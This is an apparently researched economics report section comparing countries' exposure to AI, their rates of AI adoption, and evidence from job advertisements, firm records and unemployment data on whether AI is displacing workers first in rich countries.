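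The Atlas ranks China as the most exposed country, above every rich country, but it covers all automation, including robots and ordinary office software. China's lead may therefore come more from factory automation than from chatbots. The same ranking for AI alone would seriously challenge the view that rich countries are the most exposed. In low-income countries, rule-based software could handle more than half of the exposed tasks, such as payroll, and contemporary AI is central to only about a third of the tasks in that category worldwide.

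The Atlas also defines exposure slightly differently from the other indices, by including cost and local infrastructure. These are partly matters of adoption, a later step between exposure and job loss, so multiplying the Atlas figures by an adoption rate would count poor countries' lack of infrastructure twice. The same applies to the 25-country study once Demombynes and colleagues adjust for electricity and internet access.

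It is unclear how far the model's judgements can be trusted. A second model, given the tasks without any country context, agreed with the first on whether a task was exposed in 75% of cases. The share of tasks in which AI plays a central part has a correlation of 0.90 with the IMF's index of countries' readiness for AI, but this falls to 0.42 after Garg and colleagues remove the effect of income. The model's judgements about South Sudan may therefore largely reflect the country's poverty. The skills surveys are old and incomplete, but they at least record what workers said about their own jobs.

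The Atlas supports the surveys on one point. In every country, tasks where technology would only replace labour outnumber those where it would only assist workers, and this imbalance is greatest among the exposed tasks in low-income countries.

### The United Kingdom, Japan, the United States and Germany

The mix of jobs explains much less of the difference in exposure among rich countries, because their mixes are so alike. The table gives average scores from the index by Murugan and colleagues, with India included for comparison. Each score is an average over all workers on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.323 does not mean that 32.3% of jobs are exposed.

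| Country | Average exposure | Difference from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.333 | +0.010 |
| United Kingdom | 0.329 | +0.006 |
| United States | 0.323 | – |
| Japan | 0.316 | −0.007 |
| India | 0.217 | −0.106 |

The index gives each occupation the same score in every country, so these very small differences come entirely from the mix of occupations. Germany's score is about 5% higher than Japan's, and the gap between them is a sixth of the gap between the United States and India. If employers in the United Kingdom and Japan adopted AI equally fast and cut the same share of exposed work, a British workforce the same size as Japan's would lose 104 jobs for every 100 lost in Japan. Any much larger difference between the two countries would have to come from something other than the mix of occupations as this index scores it.

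The order of the four countries is also uncertain, because their scores lie within 0.017 of each other and the index uses broad occupational groups. There are 40 groups, and one includes both lawyers and musicians. Other sets of scores give almost the same ranking of all 141 countries, but they could still put these four in a different order.

These small gaps seem inconsistent with the IMF's figures, which put exposure at almost 70% in the United Kingdom and almost 60% in the United States. The median cutoff that Cazzaniga and colleagues used is probably part of the reason. A country with many workers in occupations just above the cutoff can have a far higher total than a country with many workers just below it, even though their jobs are nearly the same. Average scores avoid this effect because they don't use a cutoff.

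Comparing industries leads to the same conclusion as comparing occupations. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, 41% of jobs in finance and business services are exposed in high-income countries, as are 41% in transport and communications (which includes information services) and 32% in commerce. Suppose one rich country has 5 points more of its workers in finance and business services than another, and 5 points fewer in commerce. Its total exposure would be 5% × (41 − 32) = 0.45 percentage points higher. If the 5 points came instead from an industry with 15% exposure, the difference would still be only 1.3 points.

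The share of workers in manufacturing is also a poor guide to the ranking. Germany and Japan both have a larger share than the United States or the United Kingdom, yet Germany has the highest score of the four and Japan the lowest. The index is based on occupations, not industries, so an accountant at a car maker counts as an accountant. A country with many factories can have high exposure if those factories employ many engineers, buyers and clerks.

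Two countries with the same average score could still differ in ways that matter for job losses. Suppose that in one country 10% of workers are clerks with a score of 0.70 and everyone else scores 0.28. In another, 5% are clerks with the same score and everyone else scores 0.30. Both countries average 0.32, but the first has twice the share of workers in the jobs that AI is most likely to replace, so the share of clerks is worth knowing as well as the average.

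Differences in tasks may also affect how the four countries compare. Japan moved up the ranking when Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted for tasks, which could narrow or reverse its small deficit. Even among countries with fairly similar incomes, people in equally exposed occupations report doing different tasks. Detailed data are available for Chile and six European countries. At every level of exposure, workers in Chile reported much more non-routine dealing with other people than workers in most of the other six.

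### How exposed industries grew before AI

Employment is also shifting toward more exposed industries. The World Bank ranked industries by their exposure to AI, divided them into four groups and traced each group's share of employment between 2012 and 2023. The least exposed group employs 53% of workers in developing countries, compared with less than 30% in high-income countries. Over ten years, its share fell by about 4 percentage points in both sets of countries, while the most exposed group's share rose by between 1 and 2.5 points.

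Nearly all of the period came before ChatGPT, so this isn't evidence that AI creates jobs, or even that it does no harm. People were leaving farms for services long before then, because incomes were rising and farms needed fewer workers. The World Bank's ranking shows which industries AI could affect now, and those industries happened to be growing already.

Even in later data, a rise in an industry's share of employment would not rule out job losses from AI. If the share would have risen by 2.5 percentage points over a decade without AI but rose by only 1.5 with it, AI would have lowered the share by one point even though the share grew. Detecting such a loss requires comparing the actual share with what it would have been without AI.

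The trend suggests how slowly changes in the mix can close the gap between countries. If invented country B moved 2.5% of its workers from industry and farming into office work every decade, its exposure would rise by 0.75 points each time. At that pace, the 10 points that come from the mix would take more than a century to disappear. If B's offices adopted the same way of working as A's, its exposure would rise by 2 points as soon as they did.

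## How widely AI is used in different countries

AI can displace an office worker only if an employer or customer uses it. The gap in AI use between the richest and poorest countries is many times wider than the gap in exposure. Use tracks income less closely among other countries. In early 2026, for example, a larger share of people used AI in South Africa than in Japan.

### ChatGPT use by country income

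In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, while exposure was only about three times as high. These figures exclude people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations must be even wider.

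Liu and Wang based these estimates on data from Semrush, a company that tracks website traffic, counting the separate internet addresses from which people reached ChatGPT. This method can count someone with a phone, a home computer and an office computer three times, which probably inflates the figure most in high-income countries. But even if users there had twice as many addresses each as users in low-income countries, the gap in use would still be 18-fold, or six times the gap in exposure. The count also leaves out other chatbots. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes the growing use of one, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, in Africa.

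A bigger problem is the undercount of China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, though this affects only the upper-middle-income figure. In a separate ranking of countries, the World Bank replaced China's ChatGPT figure with an estimate of 53% of internet users, based on the use of other AI platforms. If China has about half of the internet users in upper-middle-income countries, that change alone would lift the group's average above the 25% in high-income countries. The 5.8% figure is therefore close to useless as a description of the whole group, but this doesn't prove that upper-middle-income countries are ahead, because people in rich countries also use other chatbots.

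### A smaller gap on a broader measure

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period. It starts from anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices (Microsoft, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

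Microsoft's figures for AI use in the second quarter of 2026 were 28.8% in the "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South", as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告* (2026). These groups correspond only roughly to rich and developing countries. The ratio between the two figures is 1.8, which is far below 36 and close to the ratio of 1.6 for total exposure. The World Bank's estimates for automation and augmentation add up to 32.9% of jobs in high-income countries and 20.7% in developing ones.

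The two measures of use differ so much partly because the Global South includes many middle-income countries with far more AI users than Mali or Burundi. The evidence that use varies much more than exposure is therefore strong for the poorest countries but not for developing countries as a whole.

Use of Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, varies widely between countries. Anthropic's *Economic Index* compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. In September 2025, the share of use was 4.6 times the share of population in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada, but only 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. However, Anthropic (2026) reported the following January that India was among the five countries with the most Claude use in total.

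People also use chatbots for different purposes in different countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that schooling was the most prominent use everywhere and made up a larger share of use in poorer countries. National user counts include students who use chatbots for schoolwork, which doesn't replace clerical work. These counts may therefore understate the gap between rich and poor countries in the use of AI at work.

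### What firms do with AI

In 2026 the World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms about their use of AI: 1,355 in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 392 in the United States, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan. All were formal businesses with at least five employees in manufacturing, construction or services. The averages below give each of the six developing countries equal weight. An agent is AI software that carries out a task on its own, often in several steps.

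| | United States | Six developing countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, all firms | 34% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Agents or automated workflows, all firms | 24% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Chatbot, firms with 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% | 1.9 |
| Agents or automated workflows, firms with 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% | 3.0 |

The gap in AI use between firms in the United States and the developing countries is wider for agents and automated workflows than for chatbots, and widest among larger firms. It is fairly small among firms with 5 to 19 workers, where 24% use a chatbot in the United States and 17% do in the developing countries.

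Among the six developing countries, firms in richer countries don't always use AI more. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported using AI about as much as American firms, while those in Mexico and Thailand, which are richer, reported using it less. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep mainly handwritten records used some form of AI, mostly chatbots on mobile phones.

The surveys provide little information about most workers in poor countries. Almost 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. None of the six countries is in the World Bank's low-income group.

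Agents and automated workflows matter more for job losses than chatbots because they can take over a whole piece of work. Suppose an insurer has 20 claims clerks. If a chatbot saves each of them 10% of the day, it frees time equal to two jobs, but that time is spread over 20 people who still handle every claim. The insurer might use it to answer customers faster. If an automated workflow settles 40% of claims from start to finish, it removes the work of eight clerks at once. Small firms have even less scope to cut jobs with a chatbot, since a business whose only clerk saves 10% of her day still needs a clerk.

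The survey doesn't measure how much work the agents do, since a firm counts as a user whether it has automated one weekly report or a whole department. Few of the surveyed firms expected AI to reduce their workforce.

Differences in institutions may help explain why firms in some countries go beyond basic AI use. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, found that its scores for countries' institutional frameworks accounted for about 72% of the variation in the share of businesses with more than basic use. This doesn't establish that better institutions cause deeper use, because the comparison covers only about 18 countries, and countries with strong institutions also tend to be richer, with larger firms and better-trained staff.

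### The United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and the United States

AI use varies much more than exposure across these four countries. The table compares the average exposure scores from Murugan and colleagues with Microsoft's estimates of AI use in the first quarter of 2026.

| Country | Average exposure | People aged 15–64 who used generative AI | World rank in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.329 | 42.2% | 8 |
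| United States | 0.323 | 31.3% | 21 |
| Germany | 0.333 | 31.1% | 23 |
| Japan | 0.316 | 22.5% | 48 |

Germany has the highest exposure of the four, but its AI use is about a quarter lower than the United Kingdom's. Japan ranked two places below South Africa, where use was 23.1%, as reported by IT-Online, a South African news site. By the second quarter, use had reached 33.0% in the United States and 24.7% in Japan, according to IT之家.

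If Britain and Japan used AI equally, a British workforce would lose only about 4% more jobs than a Japanese one of the same size, because its exposure is slightly higher. If AI use in exposed jobs differed as much as use by the whole population, and employers in both countries cut the same share of the affected work, the British workforce would lose about 95% more. Adoption could therefore explain a large difference in job losses between two rich countries with almost the same mix of occupations.

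Japan may not stay behind for long. The share of people in Japan who use AI grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and its relative increase in the second quarter was the largest of any economy. Microsoft links this growth to AI models' better performance in Japanese. On a standard test of general knowledge in Japanese, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered about 50% of questions correctly and GPT-4o about 80%, while the gap with English narrowed from 20 percentage points to 9. The timing is consistent with Microsoft's explanation, but new government policies came into effect over the same period, and Microsoft's comparison can't separate their effect from that of better models.

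The share of people who use AI is also a poor guide to the share of firms that use it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that the share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, with Denmark highest at 42%. But Microsoft estimates that 31.2% of people in Denmark use AI, compared with 47.8% in France and 44.2% in Spain. Since Danish firms lead the EU in adoption, unusually slow adoption by firms probably doesn't explain the negligible effects on Danish jobs.

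Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. The US Census Bureau estimated that about 5% to 6% of American firms used it in 2024. Yotzov and co-authors, who surveyed senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, reported in 2026 that 69% of firms did. Some of the difference must reflect two years of growth, but much of it probably comes from the questions asked and the kinds of firms surveyed, so countries are comparable only within the same survey.

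*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combined surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026 and found large gaps in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in worker characteristics and types of firms accounted for an important share of these gaps. A country with many small firms can therefore have low adoption even if each of its firms uses AI as much as a similar firm abroad.

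### How much comes from adoption and how much from exposure

The World Bank has estimated how far adoption and exposure each explain why AI is likely to raise productivity less in developing countries. It used a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu introduced in 2024, which can be simplified to:

*productivity gain = exposure × adoption × average cost saving on the affected work*

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by a total of only 0.66% over a decade. The World Bank extended his approach to 52 countries and found that expected gains in advanced economies were more than double those in emerging and developing economies. It attributed two-thirds of the difference between high-income and developing countries to developing countries' lower adoption of AI and one-third to their lower exposure to it.

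An invented example shows how such a split can arise. Suppose a rich country has exposure of 0.40 and adoption of 0.40, so AI affects 0.16 of its work. A poorer country has exposure of 0.32 and adoption of 0.25, so AI affects 0.08. With a cost saving of 10%, the gains are 1.6% and 0.8%. As in the comparison of countries A and B, each gap is weighted by the average of the other factor. The adoption gap of 0.15 times average exposure of 0.36 gives 0.054, and the exposure gap of 0.08 times average adoption of 0.325 gives 0.026. Adoption therefore explains about two-thirds of the 0.08 difference in affected work.

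Exposure and adoption are hard to separate in practice, because people in exposed jobs have more reason to use AI. A country with few programmers and analysts will have low adoption partly because it has low exposure. A calculation that measures adoption across the whole population therefore counts some of the effect of exposure as an effect of adoption. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, attributes smaller gains in poorer countries partly to a lack of knowledge-intensive services, which lowers exposure, and partly to weaker infrastructure, skills and access to finance, which hold back adoption.

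The two-thirds share doesn't apply to job losses, which depend mainly on automation exposure. That exposure differs more between rich and developing countries than total exposure does. If the same calculation uses the World Bank's figures for jobs at risk of automation (14.2% and 4.5%) and the shares of firms that use agents or automated workflows (24% and 10%), exposure accounts for about 56% of the gap and adoption for 44%. This is a rough illustration because it uses American firms to represent all high-income countries and treats the share of firms as if it were the share of work. But it suggests that faster adoption alone would leave much of the gap in job losses.

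### Who is online in poor countries

Gmyrek and colleagues sum up the effect of low adoption in poor countries as "small buffer, big bottlenecks". They argue that being offline gives workers only a little protection against losing their jobs to AI, while poor internet connections greatly limit how much AI can help them in their work.

To test the argument, they divided exposed workers in 49 countries into those with and without internet access. They had direct information on access from 32 surveys and predicted it for the remaining countries from each worker's age, sex, education, occupation and industry, and from national figures such as GDP per person. The predictions were right in 83% of the cases they could check. The 49 countries account for 43% of the world's employment, but China is missing and data for low-income countries are sparse.

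Lack of internet access greatly limits the use of AI in the poorest countries. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI, but only 10% of the people in those jobs have internet access, so 1.2% of all workers are both exposed and online. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers are exposed and all of them are online. Shop assistants, whom AI could help with stock and sales, make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau.

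Across the sample, 441.8 million jobs are in Gradients 1 and 2, where AI is more likely to assist workers than replace them. People without internet access hold 66.9 million of these jobs, or 15.1%. The true figure is probably higher because many low-income countries are missing from the sample.

The evidence for a small buffer comes from a much narrower group. Among university graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% work in jobs exposed to automation, and 72% of those workers are online. More than two-thirds of exposed workers in finance and business services in these countries are also online.

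These figures support the claim that being offline won't protect most of the at-risk graduates. They aren't evidence that low-income countries will lose a larger share of jobs than rich countries, or lose them sooner. Less than 3% of workers in low-income countries have jobs exposed to automation. If 72% of those workers are online, their jobs make up at most about 2% of employment, compared with about 14% in high-income countries, where internet access is almost universal. Employers in low-income countries would have to cut these jobs more than six times as fast as employers in high-income countries to eliminate the same share of employment.

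### Is internet access enough to predict early job losses?

Internet access affects how many people use AI. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the Global North are online, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. This difference could account for roughly half of the gap in AI use between them in early 2026. However, part of the relationship results from Microsoft's method, which uses internet access to estimate AI use.

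Internet access alone is a poor guide to where AI will displace workers first. Only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025. Japan and the United Kingdom both have widespread internet access, yet British people were almost twice as likely as Japanese people to use AI. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports lower use in countries whose main languages have little digital text for training AI, even after researchers controlled for income and internet access.

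The World Bank's firm surveys show a similar pattern. Among firms with at least 20 workers, those in the six developing countries were only 6 percentage points behind American firms on basic digital tools, such as websites, messaging apps and spreadsheets. They were 48 points behind on an index of how sophisticated their AI use was, on which large American firms score 100. Most had the basic tools, but far fewer had automated anything with AI. Firms in these countries were more likely to adopt AI if they were well managed, exported their products or had recently introduced new ones.

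The connectivity data are also a poor guide to internet access at work, because most of the surveys in the study by Gmyrek and colleagues recorded access at home or for personal use. A clerk without internet at home may work in a fully connected office, which would make the buffer even smaller than the study suggests. But a clerk who uses the internet at home may be protected from AI because her employer still keeps its accounts on paper, which would make the buffer larger.

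In export industries, job losses may depend more on AI adoption abroad than at home. For call-centre workers in Manila, adoption among foreign customers would be a better warning of job losses than internet access or AI use in the Philippines.

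## Job advertisements and company records compared across countries

If AI is displacing workers first in rich countries, employers there should already have cut hiring for replaceable jobs more than employers elsewhere. *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a background paper by Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, comes closest to testing this directly. They analysed 555 million online job advertisements posted between early 2021 and mid-2025 in 84 economies, 42 of them high-income. In high-income countries, advertisements for the more replaceable half of occupations fell by an average of 5.8% relative to the other half after ChatGPT's release. The fall in middle- and low-income countries was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

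### Comparing replaceable jobs with other jobs

The ranking of occupations behind this result measures AI-substitution vulnerability rather than exposure. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, an earlier paper on the United States by Liu, Wang and Yu, defines exposure as how useful AI is for the tasks in a job, and vulnerability as the practical likelihood that employers replace workers with AI. Judges and filing clerks, the IMF's examples, are both highly exposed, but a court could replace the clerk far more easily.

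Huang and colleagues' event study compares occupations above and below the median for vulnerability, before and after ChatGPT's release. It holds exposure constant, so a general slump in office hiring should not count as displacement. It also adjusts for how sensitive each occupation is to monetary policy, because higher interest rates would have cut hiring in mortgage lending, for example, with or without AI. The 5.8% fall is relative to less vulnerable occupations, so total advertisements for replaceable jobs could have fallen by much more, or risen.

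The gap in high-income countries widened over time. It also widened in the United States, where Liu and colleagues analysed 285 million advertisements and found that the relative fall grew from 6% to 18%, averaging 12%. That average is about twice the one for high-income countries, although the American data start three years earlier and the adjustments may not match exactly. If the two estimates are comparable, the typical rich country outside the United States had a fall of less than 5.8%.

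Huang and colleagues also found that the fall was larger in countries with higher incomes. Among countries with the same GDP per person, it was larger where more people used generative AI, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where the economy specialised more in trading digital services. One would therefore expect a larger fall in the United Kingdom than in Japan, where a much smaller share of people use AI and fewer speak English well, and in poorer English-speaking countries that export office services than in others with similar incomes. These are correlations across at most 84 countries, and the traits tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which of them matters. The link with English may partly reflect having American customers.

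### A small effect or no effect?

The World Bank plots these estimates with 90% confidence intervals, ranges calculated so that nine in ten of them would contain the true value. An estimate is statistically insignificant at that level if its range includes zero, but the range also includes other values. As an invented example, the estimate for poorer countries might be a fall of 1.5%, with an interval from a fall of 4% to a rise of 1%. The data would then be consistent with no effect, but also with a fall of 4%, which is more than two-thirds of the figure for rich countries.

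To show that two groups differ, researchers have to test the difference between them, because a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other don't prove it. The finding that displacement rises with national income comes close to such a test, and makes it less likely that the contrast between rich and poor countries is due only to noisier data in the poor ones.

An average across dozens of developing countries can also hide differences between them. Researchers have found falls in advertisements for exposed jobs in South Asia and China, for instance. A steep fall in a few countries with large outsourcing industries could barely show in an average that includes countries where hardly any employer uses AI. The World Bank calls conclusions in this area tentative and does not rule out displacement in parts of these economies that the data miss, or larger effects later.

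### Who advertises jobs online

The advertisements come from Lightcast, a labour-market data company that gathers them from company career pages, national and local job boards, and sites that compile other sites' listings (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*). These sources cover office hiring in rich countries fairly well. They cover much less of the hiring in low-income countries, where few people work in businesses large enough to have a careers page and a market trader may hire a relative without advertising.

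The sample also leans heavily towards rich countries. If the 285 million American advertisements were spread evenly over the years that Liu and colleagues studied, about 170 million would fall in the period covered by the 84-country study. The United States alone would then make up nearly a third of that study's total.

The direction of this bias is less obvious. The firms that advertise online in Kenya or Bangladesh are probably the larger, better connected ones, which are the most likely to use AI, so a small effect among them would be even smaller across the whole workforce. But online recruitment may also be spreading in these countries. If offices moved their hiring from newspapers to websites faster than other employers did, online advertisements for clerks would have risen relative to those for other jobs even if no firm hired more clerks. This would hide real displacement. Comparing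 occupations removes the problem only if both kinds of job moved online at the same pace.

Even where coverage is good, job advertisements are only a rough measure of jobs. One listing may fill ten posts or none, and firms leave listings up after they stop recruiting. When workers stop changing jobs, firms have fewer vacancies to advertise, even if nobody has lost work. This matters for any comparison that begins in 2021 or 2022, when workers in the United States and elsewhere were quitting in unusually high numbers.

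### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many office workers have also worked from home for part of the week since the pandemic, and the jobs people can do from home are largely those AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 407 million advertisements and 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, AI exposure and suitability for home working predict about the same decline in junior hiring. For an increase of two standard deviations in either one, the junior share of new hires was about 5 percentage points lower by 2025, and the share of advertisements asking for little experience was about 3 points lower. Lambert and Schindler therefore consider it premature to blame AI for the decline. Employers might be hiring fewer beginners because beginners are hard to train remotely.

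Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior advertisements in occupations exposed to AI fell considerably more than senior ones after ChatGPT's release. But the gap had opened in 2021–22, and it shows no break at the release. Differences in suitability for remote work explain the part of the gap that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT.

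This weakens claims about young workers more than the 84-country result, which concerns replaceable jobs at all levels. Huang and colleagues compare jobs with similar AI exposure, which probably removes some of the effect of remote work. Some could remain and distort the comparison between countries. Remote work is most common where there are many office jobs and good home internet connections, so it too would reduce hiring more in rich countries than in poor ones.

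### Multinationals' foreign offices in 41 countries

Job advertisements show recruitment but not how many people firms employ. To measure changes in employment, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, combined 1.25 billion job postings with 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They count a firm as having adopted AI when it advertises jobs that involve using generative AI.

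Comparing firms that adopt AI with other firms would be misleading, because firms choose whether to adopt. A company that is growing fast and hiring experienced staff may buy AI tools because it is growing, and the comparison would wrongly attribute that growth to the tools. Chandar and Klein Teeselink avoid this problem by studying companies' foreign affiliates. When a parent company adopts AI, its office in Lisbon, for example, is likely to get the same tools for reasons that have little to do with business in Lisbon. The parent's adoption therefore serves as an instrument, which changes the affiliate's use of AI but is otherwise unrelated to how the affiliate is doing.

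This example uses invented numbers to show how an instrument works. Suppose 40% of affiliates adopt AI if their parent does, and 10% of similar affiliates do if it does not. Suppose the junior share of staff also falls by 0.6 percentage points more in the affiliates with adopting parents. Only 30% of those affiliates (40% minus 10%) adopted because of the parent, so adoption must have lowered the junior share in each of them by 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2 percentage points.

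The logic fails if the parent affects its affiliates in some other way at the same time. A head office that adopts AI might also reorganise the whole group and move graduate training back to its home country. The Lisbon office would then have fewer juniors even if nobody there used the software.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that the junior share of the workforce fell in the affiliates of companies that adopted AI, mainly because senior employment grew rather than because junior employment fell. They also found evidence, which they call suggestive, of modest growth in total employment and productivity. Senior staff shifted towards occupations exposed to AI, while juniors, if anything, shifted away from them.

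A fall in the junior share of staff is poor evidence of job losses, because hiring more seniors also lowers it. In an office with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, the junior share is 30%. It drops to about 28% if the office hires seven more seniors and grows to 107 people, or if it loses three juniors and shrinks to 97.

American evidence points more towards job losses. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) followed 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and inferred which firms had adopted generative AI from their advertisements for people to introduce it. Junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms compared with others, through slower hiring rather than more departures, while senior employment changed little. Because firms chose whether to adopt, this result is more open to the objection that adopters differed from other firms in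 ways that also affected hiring. Companies may also treat their home offices differently from their foreign ones.

The 41-country results pool all the affiliates, so they don't compare rich countries with poor ones. They also describe multinationals, which are unusual employers because their offices in a developing country can have more in common with the same company's London office than with local firms.

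### The United States and the European Union

Incomes in the United States and Europe are fairly similar, but European law generally makes dismissal harder, and surveys by Bick and colleagues found large gaps in AI adoption between the two regions. If either difference had much effect on job losses, it should show up when the regions are compared.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026), in *Across the Atlantic*, applied the same method to the United States and the EU, using employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs builds mainly from online résumés. The records run from January 2021 to October 2025 and cover large firms, with about 21 million positions in the United States and 9 million in the EU. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared the fifths within the same firm in the same month. The comparison therefore excludes a decline across all of a bank's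 occupations but captures a decline in its junior analysts that its junior security guards don't share.

| Change from October 2022 to October 2025 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level employment | −8.6% | −8.1% |
| Junior-level employment | −7.2% | −6.4% |
| Associate-level employment (the next step up) | +10.3% | +17.2% |
| Entry level: most exposed fifth relative to least exposed, within firms | −3.1% | −3.2% |
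| Junior level: most exposed fifth relative to least exposed, within firms | −5.3% | −4.0% |

The regions are very similar for workers at the bottom two levels. Bagnoli and colleagues conclude that the differences are too small to say that either region has had substantially more disruption.

The American and European declines may also look alike because the two samples overlap. Any firm with more than 300 positions in both the United States and Europe is in both samples, so some of the comparison is between a multinational's American staff and its own European staff. The samples leave out smaller firms, which employ many Europeans and are less likely to have adopted AI. Alternatively, if AI adoption really does differ and the declines don't, something other than AI may be behind much of the decline in both places. Bagnoli and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect of AI.

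The study's choice of exposure measure is a weak point. The researchers tried three measures on a group of 30 large companies and kept the one that produced the neatest pattern, with employment falling further at each step up in exposure. The chosen measure scores tasks by the tone of news coverage about AI and work. For junior-level staff, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 10.5 percentage points on this measure, but only 3.9 points on a standard one. Choosing a measure because it fits the employment pattern may make the declines look more closely tied to exposure than they are. News coverage might also turn gloomy about a job because firms have already stopped hiring for it. Since the same measure applies to both regions, these problems cast more doubt on the size of the declines than on their similarity.

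The EU and the United States differ at higher levels of seniority. In a random sample of 800 firms, more exposed senior occupations tended to gain employment share in the EU, while there was no clear relationship between exposure and share in the United States. Among the 300 largest American firms, exposed senior occupations tended to lose share. In customer service, entry- and junior-level employment contracted in both regions, but associate-level employment grew significantly only in Europe. European firms may be keeping experienced people and adjusting through recruitment, as one would expect where dismissal is expensive, but the study didn't test that explanation.

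The EU also appears as a single bloc, so the results can't show differences between member countries such as Germany and Spain. The United Kingdom isn't included.

### Why unemployment rates are too coarse

*Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock* (Paul, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unemployment rose more in countries more exposed to AI, using data from 133 countries between 2010 and 2024. After 2022, each extra unit on the paper's exposure index was associated with a 0.87 percentage point higher unemployment rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.90 points lower to 2.64 points higher.

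One unit on this index is about three times the standard deviation across countries. For a country one standard deviation more exposed than another, the interval therefore runs from roughly 0.3 percentage points lower unemployment to 0.9 points higher. In a workforce the size of the United Kingdom's, 0.9 points is about 300,000 people. The test can't rule out either an increase that large or no increase at all, so it is of little use for detecting an effect that may so far be smaller.

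The comparison is imprecise and, more seriously, fails a standard check. Researchers test this kind of design on years before the event, when it should find no effect. Paul and colleagues compared 2014–16 with 2017–19 and found highly significant differences. Unemployment in more exposed countries was already on a more favourable path, perhaps because many of them were rich countries still recovering from the financial crisis. Without a common path beforehand, researchers can't attribute a later divergence to AI. The same problem undermines their other finding, that unemployment was lower in exposed countries after 2018, and Paul and colleagues accept that older differences between countries may explain part of it.

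They also use an instrument, an index of governments' readiness for AI. The instrument is valid only if it affects unemployment solely through AI, which is hard to believe because rich countries tend to score highest. Anything else that affected rich countries differently after 2022, such as energy prices or interest rates, could look like an effect of AI.

The unemployment rate also means different things in different countries. In a country without unemployment benefits, a bookkeeper who loses her job may start selling phone credit the next week, and she will count as employed. Paul and colleagues conclude that researchers can't detect the short-run effects of AI in national unemployment rates and need data on firms, industries and tasks.

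### Where employers ask for AI skills

All these studies test for job losses. There is less evidence on new jobs, but the World Bank has used Lightcast's data to count advertisements in which employers ask for AI skills, from using ChatGPT or a coding assistant at work to building AI models. The share of advertisements seeking these skills rose sharply after 2023, and in the first half of 2025 it was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. India, Argentina, Brazil and Colombia led the middle-income group. In developing countries, software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40% of the demand for AI skills in 2024.

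The countries with the clearest fall in advertisements for replaceable jobs are thus also the ones with the most demand for AI skills. That demand could narrow the gap in net losses between rich and poor countries, but probably not by much yet. Even in high-income countries, no more than about 1.2% of job advertisements mentioned AI skills. If half of all advertisements there were for the more replaceable occupations, and the 5.8% relative fall were entirely a real loss, the loss would equal 2.9% of all advertisements. AI-skill advertisements would offset less than half of that, even if they were all for new jobs.

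Most advertisements that ask for AI skills surely aren't for new jobs. A firm that adds "experience with AI coding tools" to its usual advertisement for a programmer still wants one programmer. Counting these advertisements also leaves out work that AI creates for people who need no AI skills, such as the electricians who wire data centres.

Developing countries get some of the work of producing AI. In those other than China, a larger share of job advertisements in AI-producing industries is for mid-level work such as data entry and telecommunications, and a smaller share is for cloud computing and model development. Data entry jobs are insecure because they are among the easiest office jobs to automate.

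### Fewer advertisements without lower employment

Huang and colleagues found fewer advertisements for replaceable jobs in rich countries, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink found no clear fall in junior employment and perhaps some growth in employment overall. These results can both be true because advertisements reflect hiring, whereas employment is the number of people in work. A company with 1,000 staff stays the same size if 150 people leave in a year and it advertises and fills 150 posts. If 120 people leave the following year and it advertises and fills 135 posts, its advertisements fall by 10% but its workforce grows by 15 people.

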